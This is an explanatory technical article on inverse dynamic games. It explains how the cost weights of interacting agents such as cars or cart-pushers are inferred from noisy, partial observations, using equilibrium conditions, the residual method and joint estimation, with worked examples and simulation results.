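# Inferring the Objectives of Interacting Agents from Noisy, Partial Observations

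## What does it mean to infer the objectives of interacting agents?

An inverse dynamic game is the problem of working out, from how several agents move, what each is trying to achieve. For example, two cars might cross an open square, each heading for the side where the other started. An observer has only noisy measurements of each car's position and heading, and none of its speed. If one car swings left early, its driver may care a lot about keeping clear of other cars, or may just hate braking and prefer a small turn now to a hard stop later. The turn also depends on what the driver expects the other to do, and the other driver is making the same kind of guess. To learn what either driver cares about, the observer therefore has to work out both drivers' objectives at once.

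Roboticists mostly want to infer objectives so that a machine can share a road or a workspace with people whose goals it hasn't been told. *A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning* (2026) says this helps a motion planner copy the way experts interact and start its next plan with a reasonable guess about the other agents. Biologists have asked about the objectives of birds avoiding mid-air collisions, and economists about those of firms in a market.

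### The parts of a dynamic game

The two-car case comes from Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2021), in *Inferring Objectives in Continuous Dynamic Games from Noise-Corrupted Partial State Observations*, and it shows all the parts. The *state* $x(t)$ is the list of quantities that describe the situation at time step $t$. Here it holds four numbers per car: two position coordinates, a heading $\psi$ and a speed $v$. The *control* $u_i(t)$ is the action that player $i$ takes at that step, in this case a turning rate and an acceleration. The *dynamics* are the rule that gives the next state from both:

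$$x(t+1) = f\big(x(t), u_1(t), \dots, u_N(t)\big)$$

for $N$ players. For a car the rule is ordinary kinematics. Over a step of length $\Delta t$ the first position coordinate grows by $\Delta t\, v\cos\psi$ and the second by $\Delta t\, v\sin\psi$, while the heading and the speed change by $\Delta t$ times the turning rate and the acceleration.

Each player also has a *cost function* $J_i$, the quantity that the player tries to make small over the whole interaction. Peters and colleagues built each driver's cost from five terms: the squared distance to the goal during the last few time steps, a term that rises as the two cars get close, and the squares of the speed, the turning rate and the acceleration. The *cost weights* are the numbers that multiply these terms:

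$$J_i = \sum_{t}\sum_{j} w_{i,j}\, g_{i,j}(t),$$

where $g_{i,j}(t)$ is the $j$-th term for player $i$ and $w_{i,j}$ its weight. A driver with a large weight on closeness takes a wide detour. One with a large weight on turning holds a straighter line and leaves more of the avoiding to the other car. The weights are what the observer does not know.

Put these together and the result is a *dynamic game*, an interaction over time in which every player affects a shared state and each minimises its own cost. The players may want incompatible things, and no total exists that they all agree to minimise. That makes it unclear what "optimal" behaviour would even be. The usual answer is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing its own alone. Write $u_i^*$ for player $i$'s equilibrium strategy and $u_{-i}^*$ for everybody else's. Then

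$$J_i(u_i^*, u_{-i}^*) \le J_i(u_i, u_{-i}^*)$$

for every player $i$ and every alternative $u_i$ open to that player.

The form of a player's strategy depends on what the player can see during the game. In an *open-loop equilibrium*, each player fixes its whole sequence of controls at the start, knowing only the initial state. In a *feedback equilibrium*, each player has a rule that picks each control from the current state, so players react to one another during the game. The same costs can lead to quite different motion under the two equilibria.

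### The pushing example

A much smaller game is enough to work through by hand. Li, Chiu and colleagues (2023), in *Cost Inference for Feedback Dynamic Games from Noisy Partial State Observations*, used it in a proof. It helps to picture two people pushing one cart along a rail, each of whom would like the cart to stand at a mark. The state $x$ is a single number, the cart's position relative to the mark. It starts at $x(1) = 1$ and changes by

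$$x(t+1) = x(t) + u_1(t) + u_2(t)$$

for two moves, $t = 1$ and $t = 2$, so that the game ends at $x(3)$. The costs are

$$J_1 = \tfrac12\Big[Q_1\big(x(1)^2 + x(2)^2 + x(3)^2\big) + u_1(1)^2 + u_1(2)^2\Big],$$

$$J_2 = \tfrac12\Big[Q_2\big(x(1)^2 + x(2)^2 + x(3)^2\big) + 2u_2(1)^2 + 2u_2(2)^2\Big].$$

The weights $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ set how heavily players 1 and 2 are penalized when the cart is off target. Player 2's penalty for effort is twice player 1's. The observer has to infer $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, whose true values are both 1.

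Both players want the cart moved, but each would rather the other moved it. If neither pushes, the cart stays at 1 and each player's cost is $\tfrac12 \cdot 3 = 1.5$. If player 1 alone pushes the cart all the way to the mark on the first move, player 1's cost is $\tfrac12(1 + 1) = 1$ and player 2's is only 0.5. Standing still is therefore not an equilibrium, because player 1 can lower its cost by changing only its own strategy. If player 2 alone made the same push, its cost would be $\tfrac12(1 + 2) = 1.5$, the same as if neither pushed, though a gentler push would lower it.

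### From costs to behaviour, and back

The *forward problem* is to find an equilibrium given the dynamics, the starting state and every player's cost function. In the pushing example, that means taking $Q_1 = Q_2 = 1$ and computing the four pushes. The *inverse problem* is to infer the costs from the behaviour. Peters and colleagues phrase it as "Which player objectives explain the observed interaction?" An *inverse dynamic game* is the problem of finding cost functions for which the observed behaviour is an equilibrium.

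In *Inverse Open-Loop Noncooperative Differential Games and Inverse Optimal Control*, Molloy, Inga and colleagues formally state the problem for differential games, which are dynamic games in continuous time. They assume that the observer knows the dynamics, the controls available to each player and the terms that may appear in each player's cost, and has a full record of the states and controls. The observer has to infer only the weights on the cost terms. These are strong assumptions. If a driver cares about something that is not among the listed terms, such as impressing a passenger, no choice of weights can represent it, and the fitted weights will spread its effect across the listed terms. Peters and colleagues point out that a neural network could replace the fixed list, though the result would be harder for a person to interpret.

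Multiplying all of one player's weights by the same positive number doesn't change that player's choices, so we can infer that player's weights only relative to one another. Setting all the weights to zero would also fit any behaviour. Molloy and colleagues avoid both problems by fixing each player's first weight at 1. In the pushing example, knowing the effort weights, 1 and 2, avoids them too.

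A full and exact record is a rare luxury outside simulation. *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* (2025) gives a broader definition, in which the measurements may be noisy, partial or missing altogether at some time steps, and the observer may be one of the players. A *partial observation* is a measurement that leaves out some state variables, controls or time steps. The link between what happened and what the sensor reports is the *observation model*, the assumed probability of each measurement given the true state. Its most common form is

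$$y(t) = h\big(x(t)\big) + n(t),$$

where $y(t)$ is the measurement, $h$ picks out what the sensor can see, and $n(t)$ is random noise, typically Gaussian with mean zero and a known spread. In Peters, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2023), in *Online and Offline Learning of Player Objectives from Partial Observations*, one version of $h$ returns each car's position and heading and drops the speed, as in the square above.

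When a sensor records position but not speed, an observer can estimate speed by subtracting successive positions and dividing by the time between them, but the division amplifies the noise. With ten readings a second and independent errors of ten centimetres in each position, the estimated speed is off by about 1.4 metres per second, roughly walking pace. Li and colleagues set a harder test, in which two cars drive for 40 time steps, the sensor never measures speed, and something blocks the view from step 11 to step 19. The observer gets noisy readings of six of the eight state variables at 31 of the 40 steps, and must also estimate the starting state.

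In the pushing example, an observer who watches only the cart can learn the sum of the two pushes from $x(2) - x(1)$, but can't directly tell how hard each agent pushed, even when the measurements of $x$ are perfect.

### Why the agents cannot be fitted one at a time

An agent's objective can't always be inferred from its own motion alone, because the agent may be acting to influence another. In a two-car test by Li and colleagues, the lead driver wants to bring the *following* car into a particular lane. The leader's true objective puts a weight of 0 on its own sideways position and 8 on the follower's. The follower wants to line up with the leader and keep a steady speed. The leader steers into the lane only because the follower will react, and would have no reason to do so with no car behind it. An observer who fitted the leader alone, using terms for its own position, speed and effort,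 would wrongly conclude that it prefers that lane.

In the pushing example, someone who made the same mistake and modelled only player 1 would attribute all of the cart's movement to player 1 and so overestimate $Q_1$.

Agents with different objectives cannot generally be treated as one team with a single shared cost. Peters and colleagues make this point in their 2021 paper about cars changing lanes on a crowded highway, where each driver wants to hold a preferred speed and keep a safe distance. These goals conflict, so the drivers adjust to one another, and the resulting behavior need not match the plan that a single controller of all the cars would choose.

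An observer can sometimes infer each player's objective separately. In an open-loop equilibrium, each player treats the others' controls as fixed. If the observer has an exact record of every state and control, the others' recorded behaviour can therefore be plugged into the equations for the weights, which split into a separate set for each player. This split no longer holds when measurements are noisy or incomplete. Peters and colleagues argue in the 2023 paper that fitting the players separately then discards information, because the requirement that all the paths form an equilibrium together helps to fill in what the sensor missed. For example, one driver's swerve is evidence about the other car's speed. If the players react to each other as they go, the observer needs to know the others' reactions as well as their recorded moves to solve one player's problem separately.

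### Where the question came from

The one-player version is older. Engineers normally chose a performance index, or cost function, and computed the controller that minimised it. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) started from a given controller and asked for all the performance indices under which it would be optimal. He answered this only for linear systems with a single control variable, a fixed linear control law, quadratic costs and a fully measurable state. For these systems, a stable controller is optimal for some index exactly when its feedback dampens the effect of variations in the system's components at every frequency. Kalman also found that one controller is often optimal under more than one cost, as Molloy, Inga Charaja and colleagues note in *Inverse Optimal Control and Inverse Noncooperative Dynamic Game Theory*.

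Within a year, Obermayer and Muckler (1965) extended the question to people in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA. They were unhappy that engineers chose performance indices by trying one after another until the resulting controller looked good. They asked instead what a human operator might be optimising, if anything, and applied the inverse method to existing mathematical models of people doing tracking tasks. The data were inconclusive. Some trends were consistent with an optimising operator, but some of the models did not fit the theory.

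In computer science, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described the problem in their 2000 paper *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. *Inverse reinforcement learning* means extracting the reward function behind observed, optimal behaviour. A reward is the negative of a cost, so the agent tries to maximise it. Ng and Russell wanted to teach machines skills by example and to find out what natural systems, such as animals, are optimising. Like Kalman, they found that many different rewards fit the same behaviour.

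Researchers were late to study the inverse problem for games. Rufus Isaacs introduced two-player dynamic games in the 1950s and 1960s, and Starr and Ho extended them to any number of players in 1969. According to Molloy and colleagues, the inverse problem was first taken up by Fujii and Khargonekar in 1988 and by Carraro in 1989, who studied the preferences of European central bankers. Economists continued this work, mostly on systems with a finite number of states or actions. Leading control journals published almost nothing on recovering costs from recorded behaviour, for one player or several, before 2018. *Inverse Linear-Quadratic Gaussian Differential Games* (2025) still describes the case of several players and random disturbances as "largely unexplored". *Infinite-Horizon Inverse Linear-Quadratic Differential Games with State- and Control-Dependent Noise* (2026) returns to Kalman's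 original demand for *all* the costs. For one class of such games, it describes every combination of cost parameters, across all players, that is consistent with an observed feedback equilibrium.

### Reproducing, predicting, recovering

How good an inferred objective is depends on what the observer wants it for. The weakest test is whether it reproduces the observed motion, which the observer can check by solving the game again with the estimated weights and comparing the cars' computed paths with the observed ones. A stricter test is whether it predicts new motion, either later in the same encounter or from a different starting point. The strictest is whether the estimated weights match the players' true weights.

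The 2023 paper by Peters and colleagues scores reproduction, prediction and recovery separately. The reproduction score is the average distance between the true positions and the positions in the re-solved game. The prediction score applies the same measure to the ten time steps after the last measurement. Li and colleagues also test prediction from starting states that were not in the data. For recovery, Peters and colleagues compare the direction of each player's estimated weight vector with the true one and ignore its length, since scale has no effect on behaviour. This requires the true weights, which the experimenters have because they wrote the simulation. A human driver's true weights are unknown, so studies of real people have to rely on the other two measures or on indirect evidence.

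An inferred objective can reproduce observed behavior yet fail to predict what an agent will do next. For example, if a driver stays behind a slow truck, the record fits both a strong wish to keep a safe distance and a preference for low speed. These two explanations imply different behavior only once the truck turns off.

An observer can also predict behaviour without recovering the objectives behind it. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a learner can perform nearly as well as an expert, as measured by the expert's own reward function, without learning that function. Ramachandran and Amir accordingly treated learning the reward and learning the behaviour as different tasks, since some applications, such as finding out people's preferences, require the reward itself. In the pushing example, the observer can forecast the cart's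 motion from a new starting point using only the total push at each position, which more than one pair of weights may produce. The observer needs $Q_2$ itself to determine how much player 2 minds the cart being off the mark, or how player 2 would push with a different partner.

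## How are objectives recovered when every state and action is recorded exactly?

An observer with an exact record of every state and control can find the cost weights without solving the game. At an equilibrium, no small change to a player's own controls can lower that player's cost. The observer can write this condition as equations, substitute the recorded states and controls, and solve for the weights. An alternative is to guess the weights, compute the equilibrium, compare it with the record and guess again, but this requires solving a whole game for every guess.

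### The equilibrium conditions

Suppose the players make $T$ moves, so that the states run from $x(1)$ to $x(T+1)$. In an open-loop equilibrium, player $i$ takes everyone else's controls as given and picks its own to minimise $J_i$. It can't pick the states freely, because they have to obey the dynamics. The standard tool for such a problem is a *Lagrangian*, which adds each constraint to the cost, multiplied by a new unknown. Each player has its own:

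$$L_i = J_i + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lambda_i(t)^\top\Big[f\big(x(t),u_1(t),\dots,u_N(t)\big) - x(t+1)\Big].$$

The bracket is zero whenever the motion obeys the dynamics. The multiplier $\lambda_i(t)$ is called the *costate* and has one number per state variable. The costates let us treat the states and player $i$'s controls as free variables and set the derivative of $L_i$ with respect to each to zero.

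Take the state first. $x(t)$ appears in the cost, in the rule that produces $x(t+1)$ and, with a minus sign, in the bracket one step earlier. Setting the slope to zero gives

$$\lambda_i(t-1) = \nabla_{x(t)} J_i + A(t)^\top \lambda_i(t), \qquad \lambda_i(T) = \nabla_{x(T+1)} J_i.$$

Here $\nabla_{x(t)} J_i$ is the direct effect of the state on player $i$'s cost, and the matrix $A(t)$ holds the derivatives of the next state with respect to the current one. Working backwards from the last step shows that the costate $\lambda_i(t)$ is how much player $i$'s cost changes per unit of a small change in $x(t+1)$, counting both the immediate cost and everything the change leads to later. For two cars crossing a square, one entry of driver 1's costate is how much driver 1's cost would rise per metre if the other car were further to the left. The same shift would change driver 2's cost by a different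 amount.

Setting the slope in player $i$'s own control to zero gives

$$\nabla_{u_i(t)} J_i + B_i(t)^\top \lambda_i(t) = 0,$$

where $B_i(t)$ holds the derivatives of the next state with respect to that control. The first term is what a little more control costs directly, and the second is the price of what it does to the state. A driver brakes up to the point where braking slightly harder would cost as much in discomfort as it saved in later danger.

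These equations for all players, together with the dynamics, are the *equilibrium conditions*, which optimisation textbooks call the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions. In continuous time, the same conditions follow from Pontryagin's minimum principle, which Molloy and colleagues use. Because of the open-loop assumption, the equations have no term for how the other players would change their controls if the state changed.

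### Why the equations split by player

Each player's cost is a sum of known terms times unknown weights, so its slopes are too:

$$\nabla_{x(t)} J_i = \sum_j w_{i,j}\,\nabla_{x(t)}\, g_{i,j}(t),$$

and likewise for the control. An exact record turns the slopes of the terms, $A(t)$ and $B_i(t)$ into plain numbers. The only unknowns left are player $i$'s weights and costates, and both enter linearly. Peters and colleagues point out that this holds even when the dynamics are nonlinear, as they are for cars.

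Player $i$'s equations contain no other player's weights or costates, so the observer can solve for each player separately. Awasthi (2019), in *Forward and Inverse Methods in Optimal Control and Dynamic Game Theory*, showed that this separation also works when the states and controls are constrained.

There are usually far more equations than are needed to find the weights. With two cars, the state has eight entries and each driver has two controls, so each time step gives ten equations per driver and adds eight unknown costates. That leaves two spare equations per step, or about fifty over 25 steps, to determine five weights, one of which the observer has already fixed at 1. But some of these equations may be redundant. Molloy and colleagues derive tests for whether the weights are unique, and a record can fail them if it is too short or if the state never changes. For example, if a cart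 starts at its target and stays there, the observer can't determine how heavily any agent's objective penalizes distance from the target.

### The pushing example with one move

Cut the pushing example down to a single move, so that the cart goes from $x(1) = 1$ to $x(2) = 1 + u_1 + u_2$. Player 1's costate is then $\lambda_1 = Q_1 x(2)$, and its control condition is $u_1 + \lambda_1 = 0$. Player 2 pays double for effort, so its conditions are $\lambda_2 = Q_2 x(2)$ and $2u_2 + \lambda_2 = 0$. Eliminating the costates gives

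$$Q_1 = \frac{-u_1}{x(2)}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{-2u_2}{x(2)}.$$

Suppose the observer records $u_1 = -0.4$, $u_2 = -0.2$ and a final position of 0.4. Then $Q_1 = 0.4/0.4 = 1$ and $Q_2 = 2(0.2)/0.4 = 1$, which are the true values. Both players put the same weight on the cart's final position, even though player 2 pushed half as hard.

Suppose the observer misreads the final position as 0.5 but still records the controls exactly. The estimate of $Q_1$ drops to 0.8. If the observer reads 0.3 instead, it rises to 1.33. The estimate of $Q_2$ shifts by the same amounts. The two misreadings are equally far from the true position, but their estimates average 1.07 because the reading is in the denominator. If both misreadings were equally likely, the estimate would be too high on average.

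The error can't be detected from the fit, because each player has one equation and one unknown, and $Q_1 = 0.8$ satisfies player 1's condition exactly. It can be detected only by checking the dynamics, since $1 - 0.4 - 0.2$ is 0.4, not 0.5.

### When no weights fit exactly

With more equations than unknowns, even a slight error in the record usually means that no set of weights satisfies them all. The *residual method* chooses the weights that violate them least. Write $r_i^x(t)$ and $r_i^u(t)$ for the amounts by which player $i$'s state and control conditions miss zero. The method solves

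$$\min_{w_i,\,\lambda_i}\; \sum_t \Big(\|r_i^x(t)\|^2 + \|r_i^u(t)\|^2\Big)$$

for each player, with the recorded states and controls held fixed. This is ordinary least squares.

Suppose the observer also watches a second round of the one-move game, this time starting at 2. Everything doubles, so player 1 pushes by $-0.8$ and the cart stops at 0.8. The observer reads this round correctly but still has the misread stopping position of 0.5 for the first. Player 1's two conditions are now $-0.4 + 0.5\,Q_1 = 0$, which gives $Q_1 = 0.8$, and $-0.8 + 0.8\,Q_1 = 0$, which gives $Q_1 = 1$. The least-squares estimate is $Q_1 \approx 0.94$. The second round has moved the estimate most of the way from 0.8 back to the correct value of 1, and because no single $Q_1$ satisfies both conditions, the remaining violation now shows that something is wrong.

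Peters and colleagues credit Rothfuß and others (2017) with the method for games, and Awasthi and Lamperski (2020) with extending it to handle limits on states and controls. According to a book by Molloy and colleagues, two groups presented similar papers at the same congress in 2017. One, in Karlsruhe, wanted to model drivers who share control with a machine, and the other, in Australia, was studying the flight of birds as a guide for autonomous aircraft. *Inverse Dynamic Games Based on Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) presents a variant that treats the players' choices as partly random.

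Limits matter because a control at its limit can break the control condition. A driver whose brake pedal is already on the floor might want to brake harder, so the slope there need not be zero. Molloy and colleagues handle this with a second version of the method, which makes the costate equations hold exactly and measures the violation of the control condition only at chosen moments when the control is inside its limits.

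This second version can also recover weights that the first one misses. In a one-player test, the state starts at 1 and changes at a rate equal to the control $u$ for three units of time. The cost has terms $u^2$, $x^2$ and $xu$, with weights 1, 5 and 2. The last term amounts to a penalty on the final position, because $2xu$ is the rate at which $x^2$ changes. Molloy and colleagues' first version cannot determine this weight because it does not impose the end condition on the costate. Their second version imposes that condition and recovers all the weights from data at just two times, the start and the finish.

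*Constraint Learning in Multi-Agent Dynamic Games from Demonstrations of Local Nash Interactions* (Zhang, Chiu and Chou, 2025) uses the same equilibrium conditions to learn the limits, meaning which states the agents treat as unsafe.

### Strengths, and a catch

If the costs are linear in the weights, the residual method solves a *convex* problem. The violation is a sum of squares of linear expressions, so any local minimum is also a global minimum, and a standard solver will find it from any starting point. In *Trustworthiness of Optimality Condition Violation in Inverse Dynamic Game Methods*, Karg, Kienzle and colleagues (2024) compared the method's speed with that of a search that solves the game again for every guess. The residual method took 0.55 seconds on average, and the search took about 4,400 seconds.

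The residual method also needs only a *local* equilibrium, one that small changes can't improve on. Two robots swapping places can pass each other on the left or on the right, and both may be equilibria. The residual method works with whichever one happened. A method that solves the game again may find the mirror image instead, which would make a good fit look bad. Karg and colleagues therefore had to solve each game twice in their search, starting the second time from a mirrored path.

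Objectives can be recovered very accurately from clean data when the game is correctly specified. Molloy and colleagues simulated two players avoiding a collision in three dimensions, based on a model of birds in flight, with seven cost terms per player. The first version of their method recovered every weight to within 0.05%, and the second to within 0.17%. They attributed the remaining errors to the numerical solver.

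The residual measures how much the conditions are violated, so it can be small even when the estimated weights produce a path far from the observed one. Karg and colleagues simulated two robots crossing paths, with no noise and the right cost terms. The residual method reached a violation of about $10^{-7}$, but solving the game with the estimated weights gave a path error of about 2,800 on their scale, where zero was possible. Their cost for missing the target allowed a path to satisfy the conditions without being an equilibrium. When they forced the weights on reaching the target to be large, the violation rose to 0.0028 and the path error fell to 12.6. A low residual is therefore weak evidence until the observer solves the game with the estimated weights and compares the paths, which takes one solution per fit rather than thousands.

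### Smoothing first, fitting second

Real sensors rarely record controls. They record positions, and the observer has to work out the rest. Subtracting successive positions, already rough for speed, is hopeless for acceleration: the same ten-centimetre errors put it off by about 24 metres per second squared, more than twice what a car can manage under hard braking. The usual repair has two stages. In the first, the observer finds the trajectory that best matches the measurements $y$ among all those that obey the dynamics:

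$$(\tilde{x}, \tilde{u}) = \arg\max_{x,\,u}\; p(y \mid x, u) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x(t+1) = f\big(x(t), u_1(t), \dots, u_N(t)\big).$$

With Gaussian noise, this means finding the drivable path closest to the dots. In the second stage, the observer treats $\tilde{x}$ and $\tilde{u}$ as an exact record and applies the residual method. Peters and colleagues added the first stage to the earlier methods to test them on noisy, partial data. Karg and colleagues did something similar with people steering simulated robots. They recorded positions fifty times a second and computed the controls by numerical differentiation and spline smoothing.

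The first stage loses information because it does not use the game's equilibrium conditions. In the pushing example with both moves, these conditions give $u_1(1) = -Q_1\big(x(2)+x(3)\big)$ and $u_1(2) = -Q_1 x(3)$, and player 2's pushes follow the same pattern at half the size per unit of $Q_2$. The ratio of first push to second must therefore be the same for both players, for any weights. With the true weights it is 3.5. The smoothing step treats the four pushes as four free numbers, but only $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are free. It can therefore return a path on which player 1's ratio is 5 and player 2's is 2, which no pair of weights could produce.

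The second stage can't undo this because it holds the trajectory fixed, so it can only look for the weights that best fit an impossible path. An error in one player's path can also distort the objective inferred for another. If smoothing puts car 1 half a metre too close to car 2, the observer may conclude that driver 2 cares little about keeping a distance, and driver 2's equations can't correct car 1's position.

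How much damage this does depends on the problem. In a one-player test by Karg and colleagues, with noise added to both states and controls, the residual method's weights gave almost the same path as the best-fitting ones. The test was easy because they varied only one weight and held everything else at its true value. According to *Inferring Foresightedness in Dynamic Noncooperative Games* (2024), residual methods can do badly with noisy observations. In simulations by Peters and colleagues, the two-stage procedure lost accuracy much faster than joint estimation as the noise grew.

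## How are objectives recovered when observations are noisy and incomplete?

Smoothing the observations first and then fitting the cost weights goes wrong because the observer fixes the trajectory before using what the equilibrium conditions imply about it. In *joint estimation*, the observer estimates the true trajectory and the cost weights together, and accepts only trajectories that satisfy the equilibrium conditions for those weights. Peters and colleagues introduced the method for dynamic games in 2021, building on an approach that Albrecht and others used in 2011 to imitate one person's reaching movements. In 2023, Peters and colleagues extended the method to interactions that are still under way.

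### Estimating the path and the weights together

Collect every player's equilibrium conditions, including the dynamics, into one long list $G$. Every entry of $G$ is zero when the trajectory, the costates and the weights fit together. Joint estimation solves

$$\max_{w,\,x,\,u,\,\lambda}\; p(y \mid x, u) \quad \text{subject to} \quad G(x, u, \lambda; w) = 0,$$

where $p(y \mid x,u)$ is the observation model. If the noise is Gaussian and equally large in every measurement, this is the same as minimising

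$$\sum_t \big\| y(t) - h\big(x(t)\big) \big\|^2$$

under the same constraint. Put in words, the observer looks through all the paths that are equilibria for some choice of weights, picks the one that passes closest to the measurements, and reads off its weights.

The residual method holds the trajectory fixed and allows small violations of the equilibrium conditions. Joint estimation instead enforces those conditions exactly, so all the misfit is between the estimated trajectory and the measurements. It also estimates the starting state, so a bad first measurement does less harm. If the observer has several recordings of the same players, each recording gets its own trajectory and costates, but all of them share one set of weights.

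### Filling in what the sensor missed

The constraints determine any speed that the sensor never recorded, since the sum of squares has no term for it. A car's speed has to carry it from one estimated position to the next, and its changes in speed have to be ones its driver would have chosen, given the weights and the other car's path.

In the pushing example, suppose a sensor reads the cart's position after each move, getting 0.323 and 0.129, and a force gauge on player 1's handle records a first push of $-0.452$ and then breaks. Player 1's condition for the first push is $u_1(1) = -Q_1\big(x(2)+x(3)\big)$, so $Q_1 = 0.452/0.452 = 1$. The condition for the second push, $u_1(2) = -Q_1 x(3)$, then gives $-0.129$ for the push the gauge missed. The cart moved by $-0.677$ and then by $-0.194$. Subtracting player 1's pushes leaves about $-0.23$ and $-0.065$ for player 2, whose pushes were not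 measured. Either push gives $Q_2 = 1$.

The dynamics alone would not have been enough, because they determine only the sum of the two second pushes. With noisy readings, the numbers would not agree as closely, but there are three measurements for two weights, so least squares can use the extra measurement to average out some of the error.

The filled-in pushes are not checked against any measurement, so their accuracy depends on whether the players were at the assumed kind of equilibrium.

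### Why the problem is hard to solve

With an exact record, the unknown weights multiply known numbers, so the residual method reduces to ordinary least squares. In joint estimation the weights multiply states that are also unknown, which makes the problem nonconvex even in a *linear-quadratic game*, one with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, whose equilibria follow from matrix equations. The pushing example is such a game, and its condition $u_1(2) = -Q_1 x(3)$ contains a product of two unknowns. The condition is satisfied by $Q_1 = 1$, $x(3) = 0.4$ and a push of $-0.4$, and also by $Q_1 = 3$, $x(3) = 0.2$ and a push of $-0.6$. If the problem were convex, the midpoint of these two solutions would satisfy it too. But the midpoint is $Q_1 = 2$, $x(3) = 0.3$ and a push of $-0.5$, and the condition requires a push of $-0.6$ for those values of $Q_1$ and $x(3)$.

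Cars add a second difficulty because the costates multiply the derivatives of the dynamics, and for a car those derivatives depend on heading and speed, which the observer is also estimating.

A solver for a nonconvex problem improves a starting guess step by step and can get stuck at a local optimum. Peters and colleagues take their starting guess from the smoothing stage of the two-stage procedure. They then add the remaining equilibrium conditions and solve again, still allowing the states and controls to change. This worked well in their tests but isn't guaranteed to work elsewhere. As with the residual method, a path that satisfies the equilibrium conditions may still not be an equilibrium, so it needs a separate check.

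The weights must also be restricted, because all-zero weights fit any behaviour. With them, the solver could match the measurements as closely as smoothing does without revealing anything about the player. In the two-car study, Peters and colleagues therefore make the weights sum to one and keep the weights on turning and accelerating above zero. In the 2023 paper's linear-quadratic example, they keep every weight above a small positive number.

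### The two-car study

The main test used the two cars crossing an open square, with five cost terms per driver. Peters and colleagues fixed the true weights, computed an equilibrium, and added Gaussian noise to it at 22 different levels, with 40 random sequences at each level. Each of the 880 sequences covers a single 25-second encounter. They ran every sequence twice, once with noisy readings of the full state and once with position and heading only. The baseline was the two-stage procedure of smoothing followed by the residual method.

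Their recovery score, which compares only the directions of the estimated weights $\hat{w}_i$ and the true weights $w_i$, is the *cosine error*:

$$D_{\cos} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{w_i^\top \hat{w}_i}{\|w_i\|\,\|\hat{w}_i\|}.$$

It is 0 when the directions agree and, for weights that can't be negative, at most 1. Their reproduction score is the *position error*, where $\hat{p}_i(t)$ is a position in the re-solved game and $p_i(t)$ the true one:

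$$D_{\text{pos}} = \frac{1}{NT}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big\|\hat{p}_i(t) - p_i(t)\big\|.$$

The cosine error can be low even when the estimates of small weights are far off. If a driver's true weights are 10 and 0.1 and the estimates are 10 and 0.5, the second estimate is five times the true weight, yet the cosine error is below 0.001.

Without noise, both methods recovered the weights, even from position and heading alone. With noise, the two-stage procedure rapidly lost accuracy, and missing speeds made this worse but made little difference to joint estimation.

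The two-stage procedure sometimes estimated weights that described a game so badly conditioned that the solver could not find an equilibrium, for example because the cost of being near the other car far outweighed the cost of steering. Such weights are useless for prediction. This happened in 104 of 880 cases (about one in eight) when the full state was observed, and in 218 of 880 (about one in four) when only position and heading were. It never happened with joint estimation, which is roughly what one would expect, since joint estimation has to produce a path that satisfies the equilibrium conditions along with its weights, and the residual method does not.

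### Interactions that are still going on

A robot in traffic has to work out what the other driver wants before the encounter is over. Joint estimation can do this with a small change. If the observer has seen the first $s$ of $T$ steps, the sum of squares includes only those steps, but the equilibrium conditions still cover the whole game. The solution is then an estimate of what happened up to step $s$ and a forecast of the remaining steps.

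In the 2023 paper, Peters and colleagues tested this on the two cars. They gave each method between 5 and 15 of the 25 steps, with noise of standard deviation 0.05, and used 40 sequences for each length. Each method inferred the weights and predicted the next ten steps. Joint estimation from 5 steps reliably outperformed the two-stage procedure from 15.

One of their sequences shows why. The second car turns left well before the first car is close, because going straight would later bring them too near each other. After ten steps, joint estimation explains the turn by a modest weight on closeness that only starts to matter further along the path. The residual method has equations only for the steps with data, so it effectively assumes that the game ends when the data do. The cars never get close in that shortened game, so only an enormous weight on closeness can explain the early turn. The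 method then forecasts that the cars will rush away from each other.

The pushing example has a small version of the same problem. Suppose the observer has seen the first move exactly, with pushes of $-0.452$ and $-0.226$ that leave the cart at 0.323. If the game ended there, player 1's condition would be $u_1(1) = -Q_1 x(2)$, giving $Q_1 = 1.4$, and $Q_2$ would also be 1.4. Both are 40% too high, because the players were also taking the second move into account when they pushed. An observer who knows that a second move is coming uses the full conditions. The only final position that fits them is 0.129, which gives a weight of 1 for both players.

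So part of the advantage comes from having more information. In the two-car test, the estimator was given the length of the game and each car's destination. An observer at a real junction would have to guess the length and often infer the destinations.

### Five cars and a moving window

Peters and colleagues repeated the noise study with five cars on a highway, where each driver has a target lane and a preferred speed instead of a destination. Joint estimation again did better on both measures. Removing the speed readings barely changed the two-stage procedure's cosine error but made its position error much worse. They attribute this to some weights affecting the motion far more than others. Joint estimation fits the weights by matching the resulting path to the measurements, so the weights that matter for the path take priority. The two-stage procedure minimises violations of the equilibrium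 conditions, whether or not they have much effect on where the cars end up.

Highway traffic has no natural end, so a problem that grew with every new measurement would soon be too big to solve. The 2023 paper therefore uses a moving window. At each step, the estimator takes the last 5 seconds of data and solves together for the weights and a 15-second path covering those 5 seconds and the next 10. It then drops the oldest data, adds the newest and solves again, so the number of unknowns stays the same. The estimator treats the end of the window like the end of the game, so the cut-off problem returns in a milder form, 10 seconds ahead. Peters and colleagues show one run with five cars, in which the forecasts follow the true motion closely, but they give no error figures. Their run times for the two-car test show that the two-stage procedure is faster, as expected for a convex problem.

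All of this evidence comes from simulations that matched the estimator's assumptions. Every trajectory was a solution to an open-loop game, and the estimator assumed such a game, knew which cost terms the drivers had, and used the correct noise model. The tests are therefore good evidence that joint estimation works despite noise and missing speeds when the model is right. They did not include drivers who care about something outside the known cost terms, or who respond to the other car during the encounter rather than following a fixed plan.

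### Differentiating through a game solver

The version of joint estimation that Peters and colleagues tested has no hard limits. A real driver has a top speed, a lane with edges, and a distance to other cars that must not reach zero. Limits bring an either-or into the equilibrium conditions. If $g \ge 0$ is a limit, such as the gap to the next car minus the smallest safe gap, and $\mu$ is its multiplier, the conditions include

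$$g \ge 0, \qquad \mu \ge 0, \qquad g\,\mu = 0.$$

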